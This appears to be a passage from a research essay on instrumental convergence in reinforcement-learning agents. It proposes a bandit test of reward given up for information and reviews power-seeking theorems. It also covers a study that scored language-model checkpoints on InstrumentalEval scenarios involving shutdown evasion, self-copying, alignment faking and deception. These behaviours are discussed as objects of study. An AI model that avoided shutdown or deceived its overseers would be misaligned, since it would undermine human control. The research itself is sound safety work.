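The agent receives all these details at the start of each trial. Let $c$ be the expected loss on the first pull, $n$ the number of pulls and $v$ the value of the information per later pull. Without discounting, exploring is the better policy when

$$c < (n-1)\,v.$$

The researcher increases the reward an agent loses by exploring until the agent stops exploring, then compares this switching point with the optimal one. The table gives the largest loss that each of four agents would accept to explore.

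| Agent | Five pulls, arm pays 1 in 30% of tasks | Two pulls, same arm | Five pulls, arm pays 0.75 in 40% | Five pulls, arm pays 0.5 in 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Maximizes immediate reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximizes immediate reward plus a bonus of 0.3 for new information | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always tries the uncertain arm first | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

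A single measurement could fail to distinguish the agents. With three pulls and the original arm, for instance, the best switching point is 0.30, the same as for the agent with the bonus. The agents differ in how their switching points change across conditions. Thompson sampling would also be distinguishable, because in the original problem it would try the uncertain arm first 30% of the time for any fee below 0.5, however many pulls remained.

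To check where the credit comes from, the researcher trains three versions of the same agent. The first learns from every reward in the trial. The second treats each pull as a separate episode and gets no cross-episode credit. The third learns with the reward from the first pull, including the fee, masked. If later reward trains the exploration and the reward given up limits it, then in the original five-pull problem the first agent should switch at 0.60, the second should switch at 0, and the third should explore however large the fee is. The comparison would also show whether an agent without cross-episode credit ever gives up reward to explore, which Rentschler and Roberts' bandit scores couldn't show.

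The best switching point depends on the agent's training objective. With a discount factor of 0.8, it falls from 0.60 to 0.35 in the original problem, so an agent that switched at 0.35 would be following its objective exactly. Mistakes also lower the value of exploring, which is worth only 0.40 if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from its first pull in 10% of trials and never corrects it.

Training might fail for the reasons that Norman and Clune identified. The researcher could start with a subsidy and gradually replace it with a fee, so that the agent learns to use information before it has to give up reward to get it. Keeping some conditions out of training would also help. If an agent has only seen trials of up to five pulls, a switching point close to 1.20 in nine-pull trials would suggest that it had learned a general rule. This wouldn't prove that the agent plans, since a network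 can learn a formula without simulating the future.

Parts of this design have precedents. Norman and Clune changed how much reward an agent gives up by exploring when they cut the fixed arm's reward from 0.5 to 0. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards. Its algorithms estimate the value of information by comparing an informed agent with an ignorant one, and take account of the penalty and the number of episodes left. The designers built this rule into the algorithms. The proposed test involves almost the same variables, but would show whether an agent can learn such a rule from reward.

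### Six goals in the same environment

The instrumental convergence thesis is about many goals, and even a perfect result on this test would cover only one. A small change to the five-pull problem shows how much that limit matters.

Suppose each pull lights a lamp. The safe arm always lights the blue lamp. The uncertain arm always lights the green lamp in 30% of tasks and always lights the red lamp in the other 70%. In the original problem, green is worth 1, blue 0.5 and red 0. These three rewards can be assigned to the three lamps in six ways, and each assignment is a different goal in the same environment.

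| Reward for green / blue / red | Value of the information over four pulls | Best first pull | Reward given up on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0.5 / 0 | 0.6 | uncertain arm | 0.2 |
| 0 / 0.5 / 1 | 0.6 | uncertain arm | none |
| 1 / 0 / 0.5 | 0 | uncertain arm | none |
| 0.5 / 0 / 1 | 0 | uncertain arm | none |
| 0.5 / 1 / 0 | 0 | safe arm | none |
| 0 / 1 / 0.5 | 0 | safe arm | none |

Information doesn't hurt under any of the six goals when it is free, but it helps under only two and is worth a sacrifice under only one. Different payouts would change these proportions, but the thesis is still much easier to defend for free information than for information that requires a sacrifice.

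Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves a general result of this kind. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other set and more. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its goals are random, meaning that no outcome is favoured in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent is almost never indifferent between all outcomes.

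An agent whose goals are unknown is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. Free information never shrinks the agent's set of options, for much the same reason that it can't hurt in Good's theorem, so the result extends Good's argument to such agents.

Tarsney also considers when agents would accept a risk to get the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough risk to get it. If the larger set merely contains the smaller one, some agents will accept such a risk and others won't. The lamps are an example of the second case, since four of the six goals gain nothing from the information.

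Often neither position contains the other. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the probability of one to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is content with the rest will choose the first option, while an agent that wants only one outcome will choose the second. Tarsney proves that, without further assumptions about goals, no complete ranking of positions can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. An agent with time for only one of two experiments faces the same kind of choice, so the thesis alone may not predict which experiment it will run.

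Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may have limited predictive value, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An agent that can bring about nearly any outcome can more easily achieve almost any goal.

### The power-seeking theorems

The best-known formal results come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best return an agent can get from there. They work out what holds for "most" reward functions by swapping rewards between states and counting the results, much as in the lamp table. They prove that, under certain conditions, if one action's options include a copy of another's, the first action is optimal for at least as many of the swapped reward functions as the second.

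Shutdown is the main application. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, while an agent that keeps running can usually reach many. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the count with a Pac-Man game that has three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. The endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, so staying alive is better in the other four.

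These theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments whose state the agent can fully observe. An optimal agent in such an environment has nothing to find out, so the theorems don't directly cover giving up reward for information. A researcher could make the agent's beliefs part of the state, as VariBAD's policy does. But swapping rewards freely between those states would create goals such as being unsure about an arm, which is a very different goal from making a particular lamp light up.

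An appendix comes closer to the question of information by describing an agent that must learn how to reach five final states. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. Learning about the environment therefore increases the agent's power, but the calculation doesn't include anything the agent might give up in order to learn.

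Another appendix describes a small environment in which the action that leads to more power (3/4 compared with 2/3) has only a one in three chance of being optimal. An advantage that is large on average may help only a minority of goals. Likewise, the information from the lamps is worth 0.2 on average across the six goals but nothing for four of them.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems to agents that aren't optimal. They require only that the training process be "retargetable", meaning roughly that if one assignment of rewards produces an agent that chooses the smaller set of outcomes, swapping some rewards would produce one that chooses the larger set. This suggests an experiment in which a researcher could keep the environment fixed, train agents on many assignments of reward, and measure what share of them give up reward to get the same information and how much they give up.

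### From useful goals to actual behaviour

Counting reward functions may reveal little about any particular agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate: that something would help achieve many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because other things matter too.

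Thorstad tests Turner and colleagues' reasoning with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which a designer replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for at least as many reward functions as staying outside. Either adding these states is an easy fix for the danger, or a sophisticated agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad favours the second view. Training doesn't pick reward functions at random, so the many possible rearrangements of a good set of values don't make an agent lucky to have the good set.

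Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, partly answer the complaint that the theorems ignore training by considering only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. These goals can assign different rewards to states that never came up in training, including shutdown. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and a state that the agent can revisit indefinitely leaves the training rewards unchanged, but can turn an agent that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it. The answer depends on further assumptions, and the number of goals that fit the training data still doesn't determine how likely training is to produce each one.

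The switching-point test measures part of what Thorstad says is missing, because it shows whether an agent seeks information and how much reward it will give up to get it. But the test measures only lost reward, so it would miss any harm that the reward leaves out, such as the robot chef's broken dishes.

### Does reinforcement learning make language models more power-seeking?

If RL generally encouraged instrumental behaviour, such behaviour might become more common as training continued. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this trend by testing 16 of the many intermediate versions (checkpoints) released for OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model.

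The model first learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks answers in areas such as mathematics and coding.

Each checkpoint responded to the same 76 scenarios from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. In one scenario, the model has to report on a delayed project to a boss who may replace it. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and responses that scored at least 0.5 counted as instrumental. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check.

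| Checkpoint | Responses counted as instrumental | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% | 64.5% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| RLVR, step 800 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| RLVR, final | 11.8% | 88.2% |

Most of the rise came before RLVR began, and the rate then fell well below its starting point. Between SFT and the final checkpoint, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to not instrumental, and three changed the other way. The paper's abstract and main text give different p-values for this decline, but all are below 0.05. The rate for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end.

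The peak is less certain than the decline. At step 200 the two judges agreed on only 55% of responses, so the 46.1% depends heavily on which model judged them. The researchers also limited responses to 1,024 tokens. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer before settling on a plan, the judges would have seen less of the plan, which could explain some of the decline.

Alparslan and colleagues also checked whether alarming wording in the prompts explained the results. Alarming wording and two other features of the wording together accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores. They then removed a pattern in the scores associated with harmful prompts, and the average at every checkpoint stayed the same to three decimal places. Such an exact match suggests that the adjustment may have been unable to change the averages, so this check is only weak evidence that alarming wording doesn't explain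 the results.

The results count against the simple prediction that more RL always produces more instrumental behaviour. They are weaker evidence against the thesis itself, which concerns agents for which power or survival would be useful. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for solving a mathematics problem gains nothing in training from avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. But an RL² agent in a suitable bandit task earns more reward in training if it gathers information.

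The study doesn't test information-seeking, and a model loses no reward in its scenarios by describing a plan to avoid shutdown. Alparslan and colleagues say that a high score doesn't establish an internal goal. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model whose answers show it pretending to be aligned less often may have stopped reasoning that way or only stopped expressing it. They suggest examining the network's internals at successive checkpoints to find out which.
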